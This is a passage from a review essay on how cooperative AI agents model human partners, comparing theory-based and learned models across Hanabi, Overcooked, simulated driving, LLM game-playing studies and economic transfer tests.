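| Self-play | 10.2 (14) | 6.3 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the conventions | 9.9 (0) | 14.6 (18) |
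| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 (0) | 14.4 (18) |
| Clone | 2.1 (0) | 3.3 (0) |
| *For comparison:* proxies with each other | 22.8 (23) | 20.9 (21) |
| *For comparison:* best response to a clone of all the data | 22.6 (23) | 18.8 (19) |

With two players, an agent trained by off-belief learning, which interprets hints literally and uses no human data, outscored every tested method that used 1,000 human games. It scored lower than an agent trained with a clone of human play built from the full 100,000 games. That agent scored 22.6, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other. The choice between theory and data therefore depends partly on how many game records the designer has.

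The method used to build the proxies produced a mediocre teammate when it had only 1,000 games to learn from. Adding reward and the KL penalty raised the clone's score by more than ten points in both versions of the game, but in the two-player version, an agent trained as the best response to a clone still scored much higher. That agent did not play like a person (its cross-entropy loss on human moves was 10.8, compared with 0.86 for the clone), yet it scored nine times as much as the clone when paired with the proxies. A human-like policy is useful as a partner model, but an agent usually does better if it learns to play well with that model instead of imitating it.

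The scores for DeepSeek-R1 come from only 100 games per version, and the model had no training specific to Hanabi. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to what current models could do.

### Starting from competent play

The Hanabi proxies were trained first to imitate people and then to score well. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, reverse the order. They first train a network in self-play on many *Overcooked* kitchens, then use its weights as the starting point for behaviour cloning. Ordinary behaviour cloning starts from random weights, which amounts to assuming that people act at random unless there is data to the contrary. Yang and colleagues assume instead that people are closer to optimal than to random, so the network can use the scarce human data to learn how people fall short of optimal play rather than how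 to play the game.

The method requires a task that self-play can nearly solve and the same network architecture in both stages. One variant freezes every layer except the last, so training on human data can change only how the network turns its existing representation of the kitchen into actions.

The test used a simulated person whose settings came partly from real data. This simulated person played one game with a copy of itself in each of 40 kitchens, and half of the games served as training data. The clones then played in five kitchens that were not in the training data. The clones received the full layout as 910 numbers, instead of the few dozen hand-picked features given to earlier clones.

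The ordinary clone never delivered any soup in any of the five kitchens. The clones that started from self-play weights earned rewards much closer to the simulated person's, and freezing the layers helped a little more, especially in the harder kitchens. But all the clones had almost the same prediction loss. People in *Overcooked* wait on about 55% of steps, and the ordinary clone achieved a low loss mainly by giving too much probability to waiting. A designer therefore couldn't have used prediction loss alone to tell which clones could deliver soup.

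Agents were then trained with each of these clones as the partner. When the agents worked with the simulated person, those trained with the improved clones earned the most in almost every kitchen, sometimes by a small margin. Agents trained with the ordinary clone did worse than self-play agents, so using a poor human model was worse than assuming that the partner plays well.

The clones' competence clearly came from their starting point, since 20 games were too few to teach it. The starting point's effect on their realism is less clear, because the prediction loss barely changed. The test also suited the method because, by the researchers' own account, people in these kitchens differ from self-play agents mainly in speed, so a good player that learns to wait more often is already a fair imitation of a person. In Hanabi, a clone that started from self-play weights would first have to unlearn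 private hint conventions, using the same small set of records. No real people played the 40 games or partnered with the agents.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their clones could serve as the human reference in KL-regularised training. This would combine the two approaches. Self-play would teach the basic skills before imitation, and the KL penalty would preserve human habits afterwards.

### Language models with a theory in the prompt

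A large language model has already learned a great deal about people from text, and it can take in the rules of a new game in plain words. But it can be a poor stand-in for a person when it is only told to act as one. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) uses theory to narrow down the possible instructions and then uses human data to choose among them.

Their main example is a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The safe request is 20, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on. A player's request therefore suggests how many steps ahead they think. In an earlier experiment with 108 students, 62% asked for 17 or 18. The language model GPT-4o, without further instructions, asked for 19 in 87% of runs.

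Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, most of which described a person who reasons a certain number of steps ahead, and searched for the mixture that best matched the students' choices. Almost half the weight went to a prompt for someone whose reasoning varies between one and three steps, and a third went to a prompt for someone whose reasoning varies between zero and five. The KL divergence from the students' choices fell from 2.7 to 0.3.

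Fitting one game well is easy, so the important tests are on other games. In two variants with different payoffs, the same mixture reduced the divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28. The researchers then designed four new games and recruited 955 people to play them. The mixture's error was 53% to 73% lower than GPT-4o's without the prompts. In some of these games, it predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' choices in the original games did.

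The largest test began with 883,320 games, some cooperative and others zero-sum, built by combining different payoffs, bonuses and ranges of choice. The researchers drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. On average, the agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the actions people took as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model. The researchers had fixed the mixture months before these games existed.

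Manning and Horton's study separates the contributions of theory and data better than most. The cognitive hierarchy and the language model each did worse alone than when combined. The study also fitted mixtures of prompts unrelated to strategic reasoning. The best mixture of historical-figure prompts was 89% Julius Caesar and barely improved on plain GPT-4o in the original game. A set of prompts that each named one number to pick matched the students perfectly, but did worse than plain GPT-4o in both variants.

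Still, these baselines were weak. A model told to always pick 17 cannot respond to a change in the rules, and there is little reason to expect a Julius Caesar persona to capture how students reason about shekels. A harder comparison would apply the same fitting method to prompts that describe flexible behaviour in everyday words, such as "you are cautious" or "you like to outwit people". If those prompts did equally well, the benefit would come from giving the model varied and sensible instructions, not from level-k reasoning in particular.

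### Fine-tuning on a utility function

Researchers can also build theory into a language model through its training data. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* to give agents preferences of their own, not to predict people. Their results are still relevant to partner models, because a simulated person also needs stable preferences that carry over to new games.

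In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. Its choices hardly changed with the payoffs. An agent that used plain GPT-4o as its partner model would therefore expect far too much cooperation from strangers.

The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples computed from a different utility function. The first function counted only the player's own payoff. The second gave equal weight to that payoff and the payoff the player would get if its partner followed the same strategy, which formalizes the question "What if everyone did this?" In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with the second function would cooperate even with a known defector, because cooperating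 is worth (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and defecting is worth (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

All the examples came from the sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first. In that game, the selfish version never returned its partner's cooperation, as its utility function requires. But it always cooperated when it moved first, even though defecting would have earned more given its stated expectations of its partner.

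The theory carried over poorly to the other games. In a trust game, one player can invest money and the other can then return part of the gains or keep everything. A selfish player would always keep everything, but the version trained to be selfish returned money 55% of the time. In an ultimatum game, the selfish version refused every offer of 15 points out of 100, although refusing left it with only 10. The moral version accepted that offer 2% of the time, while people accepted it 81% of the time. Neither utility function ever favours refusing it. Lu and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistencies to the small and narrow set of examples. The answer format may also have contributed, because its 20-character limit left no room for the step-by-step calculations in the training examples.

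The same format may explain why prompting seemed to fail for Lu and colleagues but succeed for Manning and Horton. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o in general terms to be selfish or moral, and it kept cooperating at high rates. Manning and Horton explained what reasoning several steps ahead means, let the model think through the game before answering, and used human data to choose the mixture of prompts.

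Both studies relied mainly on GPT-4o, and other language models behave differently by default. Lu and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on the same games without fine-tuning, and cooperation was almost zero in nearly every role. A designer who moves a theory-guided partner model to a new language model would therefore have to refit and retest it, even if the theory and the human data stayed the same.

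## Which kind of model makes the agent a better teammate

A partner model that predicts people better does not always make the agent a better teammate. The *Overcooked* clones that Yang and colleagues compared had almost the same prediction loss, yet only some of them ever delivered soup. A designer therefore can't choose a partner model only by testing which one best predicts held-out games. With enough recorded games, a learned model would usually win that test, but the agent built on it might not cooperate best.

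A model of drivers may also predict ordinary traffic very well but be useless for deciding whether to cut in, if its training data contains no examples of drivers cutting in. A 2019 experiment with simulated cars shows how much such a gap in the data can matter.

### A merge in simulated traffic

Swamy and colleagues put a robot car in the middle of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. A simulated human driver follows slightly behind, in the middle or left lane. The robot can merge in front of the human, who must then make room, or let the human pass and merge behind, which slows it down. Merging in front earns a higher reward, but the robot will try it only if it predicts that the human will give way.

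The simulated human plans five steps ahead and minimises a weighted sum of penalties for being close to the other car, being close to the lane edges, making little progress, using the controls harshly and leaving the road. It is also given the robot's plan, which no real driver has.

The theory-based agent assumed a driver of exactly this form, so in the first experiment its theory was correct by construction. It estimated only the weights, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the weights that best explain recorded behaviour. The agent with a learned model used a small neural network to predict the human's next actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both agents used the same planner. A third agent had no driver model and learned what to do by trial and error.

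The network's success depended on which drives it learned from.

| Training data for the network | How the researchers produced it | Effect on the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy | The robot drives near the human at constant speed | No improvement |
| On-policy | The robot drives with its current model, retrains on the result and repeats | No improvement |
| Idealised | As on-policy, plus drives that follow the best plan for the true driver | Rises to about the theory-based agent's level, with about ten times the data |

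The agent without a driver model needed several orders of magnitude more data than the others and still did much worse. It also lacked the equations of the cars' motion, which the planner had, so the result does not isolate the value of modelling the driver.

### Why the theory-based agent merged from the start

Before the comparison, both models learned from recordings of the human driving alone. They then made very similar predictions, but the robot behaved differently with each. Its planner relies on predictions of how the human's driving would change if the robot changed its plan, and the two models differed in these predictions.

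Suppose both models predict that the human will drive at 20 metres per second if the robot stays in its lane. The theory penalizes being close to another car, so it might predict 17 if the robot moves over. The network's training data included no cases where another car affected the human's driving, so it predicts about 20 either way. A planner using the theory therefore predicts that a gap will open, while one using the network predicts no gap and waits.

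The theory-based agent's success also depended on some luck, because the weight on avoiding other cars happened to be above zero after training on the solo recordings. Swamy and colleagues point out that with a different starting weight, and no data in which the robot affected the human, the agent would have got stuck just as the network did.

The off-policy data contained a mild effect, since a car driving steadily nearby influences a driver a little. Unlike the network, the theory-based model could extrapolate from this to the stronger effect of a merge. Collecting data on-policy would not fix the network, because a robot whose model predicts that the human won't make room never merges. It therefore never records a human making room, and retraining on more of these drives doesn't correct the prediction.

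The idealised data solved this circular problem by including the missing merges. To produce them, the researchers had to know the true driver, which would make a partner model unnecessary in practice. They suggest that recordings of people driving with other people could sometimes provide such examples instead, wherever people already perform the manoeuvre that the robot should learn. The idealised data may not have fully fixed the problem, since the paper reports that the resulting agent matched the theory-based agent's performance but on average still let the human pass before merging.

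### Wrong theories and a short-sighted planner

No theory of real drivers will be exactly right, so Swamy and colleagues next altered the simulated human in eight ways that broke the theory's assumptions.

| Altered driver | How it departs from the theory |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away as soon as the robot angles towards its lane |
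| Myopic | Plans one step ahead |
| Uneven distance | Minds a car ahead or behind more than one alongside |
| Bounded controls | Has half the normal limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car comes close behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot |

They fitted both models to each altered driver, giving the network idealised data where possible. The theory-based agent performed better at first every time. With enough data, the network-based agent matched it in most cases but never beat it, even though the theory was wrong about these drivers and the network could learn their actual behaviour.

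This odd result arose because the planner planned only a few steps ahead, and the theory wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a good deal. Merging therefore looked worthwhile within those few steps, but its benefit came only later in the drive, after the steps the planner had covered.

Suppose, as an illustration, that merging is worth −2 to the robot within the planning horizon and +5 afterwards, while waiting is worth 0. With a correct prediction of the human's behaviour, the planner calculates −2 for merging, so the robot waits and ends with 0. With an overly optimistic prediction, the planner might calculate +1, so the robot merges and ends with 3. A planner with a long enough horizon would choose to merge with the correct prediction too, and the wrong theory would lose its advantage. If merging were instead worth −5 after the horizon, the same optimism would leave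 the robot with −7.

So an inaccurate prediction can be useful, but only with a particular planner and task, and a designer can hardly count on two errors cancelling out. The experiment also scored only the robot's own reward. The robot earned more by cutting in on the aggressive driver, who wanted to stay in front, so its higher reward doesn't show that it was a better teammate.

A further test applied the models fitted to the original driver to the altered drivers, without refitting. The theory generally transferred better. The myopic, panicking and bounded-control drivers were slower, which made merging easier, and the theory-based agent earned even more with them than with the original driver. The network received inputs unlike its training data and predicted badly, and the agent using it earned less. The theory also did better with the aggressive driver and the one with the obstructed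 view. The blind-spot-protective and lane-predicting drivers behaved much like the original, and both models performed as well with them as before.

The transfer result somewhat overstates the theory's advantage. When the altered driver is slow, any robot that always merges will do well, even if it predicts the driver poorly. The comparison did not include such a robot, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from prediction.

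The researchers tested one kind of theory on one task, without real people, and chose the task so that influence over the human would matter. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a driver to make them move aside, and almost any prediction led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues expect learned models to overtake theories in general, given enough data of the right kind. The experiment supports only the conclusion that a theory helps most when it already includes the effect that the task depends on and the recorded data lack.

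A theory can also be wrong about how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants for a building task with eight different models of the human builder, then tested each assistant with all eight. The best training partner was piKL, a hybrid that combines imitation of people with planning. Assistants did worst when they had trained with models that treat people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. These theories were not fitted to the ways people depart from good play, whereas the driving theory had the main reaction right. The test partners were again simulated. No later study appears to have compared a fitted theory with a learned model in the same task and with real people.

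### Training without a model of people

Other researchers think the choice between theory and data matters less than it seems, because an agent that has practised with a wide enough range of partners should be able to work with people even if none of those partners was modelled on a person. This approach avoids the cost and privacy problems of recording people. If these researchers are right, the clone in the study by Carroll and colleagues may have helped mainly by making the agent's practice more varied.

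Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this with a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play and kept three versions of each: one untrained, one halfway to its final score and one fully trained. A new agent then learned to cook with partners drawn at random from these 96. Agents trained separately settle on different habits, such as which way to walk round the kitchen, and the early versions stand in for partners who are still learning. The 96 partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. It has a memory, so it can work out during a game what sort of partner it has.

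The agent did much better when its training partners included weak ones. With a human proxy, it averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 if it had trained only with the fully trained versions. With an untrained partner, it averaged 8.6 deliveries, compared with 1.0. Adding more partners helped less. Average deliveries with the proxy rose from 8.4 after training with 4 separately trained agents to 10.6 with 32, then barely changed up to 128.

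The researchers then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games across five kitchens. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with an agent trained on a clone of human players (p < 0.001). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.047). Like people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used the two pots about equally, while the other agents favoured one.

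This is good evidence that a useful teammate can learn without human data. It is weaker evidence that human data are unnecessary, because the rival agent's training drew on so few human games. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the clone the rival agent trained with. That was roughly a third of the data Carroll and colleagues had used for their clone.

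### Partners who want something else

All the partners in Fictitious Co-Play try to maximise the score, with varying success, but people may have other goals. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice because the tomatoes are far away. Every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play population learned to cook onions. When a person went for tomatoes, the agent trained with that population kept adding onions to the same pot, and the mixed soup was worthless.

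The Hidden-Utility Self-Play method gives some of the artificial partners private goals. Each goal is a randomly weighted sum of events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering soup. The researchers discard partners that behave alike, then train the agent with the rest and with partners that pursue the score. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, this agent scored 278, while three agents trained with score-seeking populations scored between 16 and 23.

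In games with 60 volunteers, the new agent's advantage depended on the kitchen. In two simple kitchens, all the methods scored about the same. In a kitchen with several recipes and three pots, teams with the new agent averaged 383, compared with 317 to 324 for the others, mainly because the new agent used a pot that the other agents neglected. When people in the tomato kitchen chose onions, the new agent scored about as well as the others, so preparing for unusual preferences did little to hurt its performance with people who had common ones. The volunteers also ranked it as the most helpful. The study did not include an agent trained on human data.

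This method still uses a model of humans. It assumes that a person maximises a utility function, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula does, but chooses the weights at random instead of fitting them. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some private goal. The behaviours the method can represent therefore depend mostly on the list of events in the utility function, and a designer who left tomatoes off that list would probably get an agent that ignores them.

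### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Variety in training can also come from the environment. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent in self-play in constantly changing kitchens, using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable ones.

A small game illustrates why training in new kitchens can prepare an agent for new partners. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. If the layout never changes, copies trained together can settle on a rule like "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from another training run that settled on the reverse. If the squares and starting positions move every time, no such rule works, and the agent has to respond to where its partner is heading. On a layout it had never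 seen, the cross-environment agent earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with new partners, compared with the 0.955 a perfect partner would have earned.

Jha and colleagues then tested the method with people in *Overcooked*. Their agent scored higher than agents trained with varied populations of partners, and participants rated it highest for cooperation among the agents in the study. This result is evidence against the claim that an agent must practise with many partners, or with a model of people, before it can work with strangers.

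But varied environments do not always prevent private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a foraging game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, the cross-environment agent scored about half as much as an agent trained with both varied partners and varied environments. Separately trained agents had again settled on different conventions.

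### Does human data still help?

Two of these studies with real people included an agent trained with a clone of human players, and their results differed. In the later study, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 80 people played with nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version that adds tomato soup.

The researchers' own method, GAMMA, learns a map of playing styles. One network compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe how a player behaved, and another predicts the player's actions from those numbers. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, whose style can fall between the recorded ones. The games can come from people or from artificial agents. In the combined version, the researchers learn the map from artificial agents' games, then use 20 to 50 human games to find the part of the map that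 matches human play and draw most training partners from there.

| Agent | Source of its training partners | Counter Circuit | Harder kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | Artificial agents | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| CoMeDi | Artificial agents chosen to be incompatible with each other | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| MEP | Artificial agents rewarded for behaving differently | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA on MEP | Styles learned from the MEP agents | 81.1 | 88.3 |
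| Clone-trained | Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA on human games | Styles learned from people | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Combined GAMMA | Styles learned from the MEP agents, centred on people | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of the 2021 result. Part of the reason may be that this version of Fictitious Co-Play used 8 separately trained agents instead of 32. That cannot fully explain the reversal, because when Strouse and colleagues made the same reduction, their agent lost only about 1.5 of its 10.6 deliveries. This version also trained for 100 million steps instead of a billion, while the clone-trained agent trained for 150 million. Neither study shows which approach is better in general, because each gave one approach more resources.

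Human data helped most in the harder kitchen. One wrong ingredient spoils a soup there, so it matters which recipes people choose. The CoMeDi population never discovered tomato soup, so practicing with those partners could not teach an agent to help make it. In Counter Circuit, by contrast, the MEP agent, which used no human data, did better than the clone-trained agent.

The combined agent had the highest score in both kitchens. Its lead over the clone-trained agent was highly significant in Counter Circuit but not significant in the harder kitchen (p = 0.43). The benefit of the human games is less certain. GAMMA on MEP, which used no human games, scored only 5 to 10 points lower than the combined agent, and Liang and colleagues report no significance test for that difference.

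### The 2026 results

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved training with artificial partners in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. They make the partners more varied by penalising them for entering certain situations. A partner that has to keep away from one corner of the kitchen finds another way to do its job, and the agent learns to fit in with it. In a study with 40 people, the agent had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. Its advantage may come partly from tuning, because the researchers adjusted its settings for each environment. They also trained most of the rival methods for 30 million steps, far fewer than Strouse and colleagues used for Fictitious Co-Play.

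Zhang and colleagues trained their agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. In games with 73 people in two kitchens, it scored significantly higher than five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and the cross-environment agent. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The result is more impressive because the agent had not trained in either kitchen, whereas all the others except the cross-environment agent had trained in those kitchens.

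The table covers the studies with people for which the full line-up of rival agents is clear.

| Study | People | Kitchens | Rival trained with a clone of people? | Outcome against that rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | 5 | Yes, from very few games | Varied partners did better |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 | 5 | No | – |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | 2 | Yes | Mixed for artificial partners; the combined agent did at least as well |
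| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | No | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | No | – |

Neither 2026 study included the clone-trained agent, so neither can show whether the best artificial partners have made human data unnecessary. The omission is serious because that agent beat every population method that did not use GAMMA in the harder kitchen tested in 2024.

Zhang and colleagues' agent also falls somewhere between having a partner model and having none. While it learns to cook, it must predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends on what its partner does. Without this prediction task in training, it did noticeably worse with unfamiliar artificial partners. It predicted human partners' movements better than chance, and more accurately in games where the team scored well. That correlation doesn't show that the predictions caused the scores, because skilled players may be easier to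 predict. But it suggests that practice with enough partners can produce a partner model inside the agent, learned from artificial behaviour instead of human records.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

*Overcooked* would be a reasonable place to run the missing comparison, because most of the parts exist. The theory-based model could use the private goals that Yu and colleagues assign to partners, with the event weights fitted to human games instead of drawn at random. A clone would learn from the same games. Both models should start from the same prior training and learn from several amounts of data, say 5, 50 and 500 games, since which one does better may depend on the amount. The games would also need to include the reactions that matter for the task, unlike the driving experiment, where the network's training data contained no merges.

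The method that turns each model into an agent must also stay the same, including the learning algorithm, the amount of training and, for a planner, how far ahead it looks. Given the driving result, it would be wise to test both a short and a long horizon. The comparison should also include an agent trained with varied artificial partners and the control for noise that Carroll and colleagues lacked. Without them, either human model could win only because it exposed the agent to more varied behavior.

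Real people complicate the comparison because they adapt to the agent, which is one reason Yang and colleagues used a simulated person. In the study by Liang and colleagues, scores rose as participants played more rounds. Random order spreads this practice evenly over the agents, but it doesn't remove the effect of having just played with a different one. Each participant's first game is free of that effect, so first games are worth analyzing separately, with enough participants to make the analysis informative. Instructions can also affect what a study finds. Yu and colleagues let people experiment freely before asking them for a high score, and the free play brought out preferences that aiming for a high score might have hidden.

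Tests with human proxies can't replace tests with people. An agent trained with one clone has an unfair advantage when the test partner is another clone, so Liang and colleagues did not use a proxy to judge their clone-trained agent. Some recent work still reports results only with artificial partners and human proxies, including *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026).

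The score should not be the only measure, because a person can make up for a poor agent by doing most of the cooking. In the 2021 study, the clone-trained agent and one trained in a population of 32 agents learning together delivered about the same amount of soup, but people preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). The researchers should also record each partner model's predictions during the games with people and compare them with what the people then do. None of the studies with real people has measured fitted theories and clones in this way, so it is unknown whether the model that predicts people better also makes the agent a better teammate.

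## Which kind of model holds up in new situations

An agent may use its partner model in situations that differ from the recorded ones in several ways, each of which tests a different assumption. The people may be new, as when an agent fitted to students works with their grandparents. The task or payoffs may be new, as when the payoff for the safe option in the stag hunt changes from 3 to 6. The rules of interaction may be new, as when the person sees the agent's choice before making their own.

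| What changes | A theory-based model assumes that | A learned model assumes that |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Newcomers have the same kinds of preferences and reasoning, with similar parameter values | Newcomers act as the recorded people did in the same situation |
| The payoffs or task | Parameters such as α stay the same, and the formula turns new payoffs into new choices | The recorded link between payoffs and choices continues beyond the records |
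| The rules | The same motives drive people under both sets of rules | The new rules lead to situations like the recorded ones |

A hybrid model relies on the theory's assumptions for its fixed structure and on the learned model's assumptions for the rest.

### Predicting the value of a gamble

Theory should have its biggest advantage when the payoffs are new. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2023), using data on 44 groups of people from 14 published papers. The people had stated the sure amount they valued as much as a gamble with two possible prizes, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

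The researchers compared two theories with two machine-learning algorithms. Expected utility theory has one parameter here, which measures how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has up to four, which account for people treating losses differently from gains and giving probabilities too much or too little weight. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which uses yes-or-no questions to sort gambles into sets and predicts one value per set. Kernel regression predicts a gamble's value mainly from similar gambles in the data.

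When the researchers fitted each model to some of a group's answers and tested it on other answers from the same group, both algorithms had lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times. A designer with data only from that group would probably have chosen an algorithm.

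The researchers then fitted each model to one group, A, and tested it on another, B. The transfer error is the model's average error on B. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also calculated

normalised transfer error = (error on B of the model fitted to A) / (lowest error on B of any model fitted to B)

A value of 1 means the model did as well without data from the new group as the best model did with it. Another measure, transfer deterioration, divides a model's transfer error by its error after refitting to B. It shows how much a designer would gain by collecting data from the new group.

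Across all pairs of groups, the normalised error of prospect theory ran from 1.02 at the 5th percentile to 2.62 at the 95th, while the random forest's ran from 1.02 to 6.42. Each range has at least an 81% chance of containing the error for a new group, if that group comes from the same sort of source as the others. The forest's error was sometimes far above prospect theory's but rarely far below it.

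### New gambles or new people?

The forest is very flexible, but prospect theory is also flexible when gambles have only two prizes. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't show that the forest learned quirks of particular groups. In a 2025 review, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, the economist Annie Liang, who worked on the gamble study, reports that prospect theory scores 0.28 on a scale where 0 means that a model can fit any pattern and 1 means that it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline.

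Andrews and colleagues found a better explanation in a study that supplied 30 of the 44 groups, each from a different country. People in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 gambles, and people in the other valued 23 of them. When the researchers used only these groups, the ranges of raw transfer error were indistinguishable across the theories and algorithms. Some separation remained in the other two measures, though prospect theory and the forest were closer than before. The theory's advantage therefore came mostly from predicting choices about new gambles, and hardly at all from predicting the choices of new people.

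A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose the data contain a single gamble, an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. An expected utility model and a decision tree can both fit this exactly. If another group values the same gamble at $4, both models predict $3, which is $1 too low. Suppose people are then offered a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, which they value at $11. The tree still predicts $3. The fitted expected utility model includes an estimate of how much people dislike risk, so it predicts just under $11.

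The researchers also used the gambles alone, without people's valuations, to predict how much worse the forest would do than prospect theory. These predictions were fairly good, which they would not have been if differences between people had caused the gap. The gap was largest when the forest was trained on one of three groups whose gambles all had the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities. Its error was then about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times after training on any other group.

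A random forest is easy to beat at this task because it predicts averages of values in its training data, so it can never predict a value higher than the highest one in that data. A neural network doesn't have this limit, though it may still extrapolate poorly, and the study did not include one. The theories kept their advantage when the researchers fitted the models to three groups instead of one, but the more varied data made it smaller.

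The study also concerns people choosing gambles alone, with no partner who reacts to them or expects anything of them, so the theories did not need to cover what people expect of others. In the driving study by Swamy and colleagues, the theory generally transferred better to altered drivers. That study is closer to the problem a cooperative agent faces, but its drivers were simulated.

### Policies in new places

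Economists face a similar problem when a government wants to copy a policy that worked elsewhere. Structural models are built on a theory of how people decide. Liang cites a study of payments to families who keep their children in school as further evidence that these models carry over to new settings better than black-box methods, but the study's evidence is more mixed.

Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, compared methods for choosing which children in Morocco a payment programme should cover. Each method could use data from a randomised experiment in Mexico and from Moroccan families without the programme. The researchers then scored each method's recommendations against a randomised experiment in Morocco.

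| Method | Kind of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect in Mexico for each age and sex | Simple extrapolation | Among the two best |
| Generalised random forest | Learned | Picked up differences peculiar to the Mexican experiment |
| Static model with a flexible component | Structural | Overfitted |
| Dynamic model with a fixed form | Structural | Among the two best |

A structural model did well, but so did a table of averages with no theory of how families decide. The two methods that did badly were both flexible, and one of them was structural. In this case, being less flexible seems to have mattered at least as much as having a theory. Gechter and colleagues call the results preliminary because they cover only one pair of countries, although data were available for seven programmes.

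This suggests that designers of partner models should run an easy test before concluding that a theory transfers well. They can compare the theory with an equally simple learned model, such as a table of how often people join at a few broad levels of payoff.

### The same people in four games

If a theory's parameters don't mean the same thing in a new game, its formula will make wrong predictions from the new payoffs. Most of the evidence for the Fehr–Schmidt formula comes from games played by different people. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had the same people play four games once each and learn the results only at the end. They analysed 61 of the 72 participants, leaving out those whose answers did not give a clear α or β.

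They estimated α, the dislike of being behind, from the lowest offer each person would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. They estimated β, the dislike of being ahead, from repeated choices between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and an equal split that ranged from £0 to £20 each. Keeping the £20 is worth 20 − 20β, so someone who starts to prefer the equal split at about £12 each has a β of about 0.4.

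The distribution of α was close to what Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, while the values of β were somewhat higher. However, each person's α and β were unrelated (correlation −0.03), and 23 people had a β larger than their α, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out.

The researchers then used each person's α and β to predict their other decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player moved first. Each player got £14 if both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator got £17 and left the other with £7. If the first player cooperates, cooperating is worth 14 to the second player and defecting is worth 17 − 10β, so second players with a β above 0.3 should cooperate.

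| Decision | People predicted to do it | People who did it | Rate among those predicted to | Rate among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Put nothing into a common pot | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate first in the prisoner's dilemma | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Return cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

In the first three rows, the number of people who made the decision does not differ significantly from the prediction, but they were largely not the people the formula had picked out. Of the 17 who put nothing into the pot, only 7 were among the 20 it had predicted. None of the differences between the last two columns in these rows is significant. A researcher who had only group totals would count all three predictions as successes.

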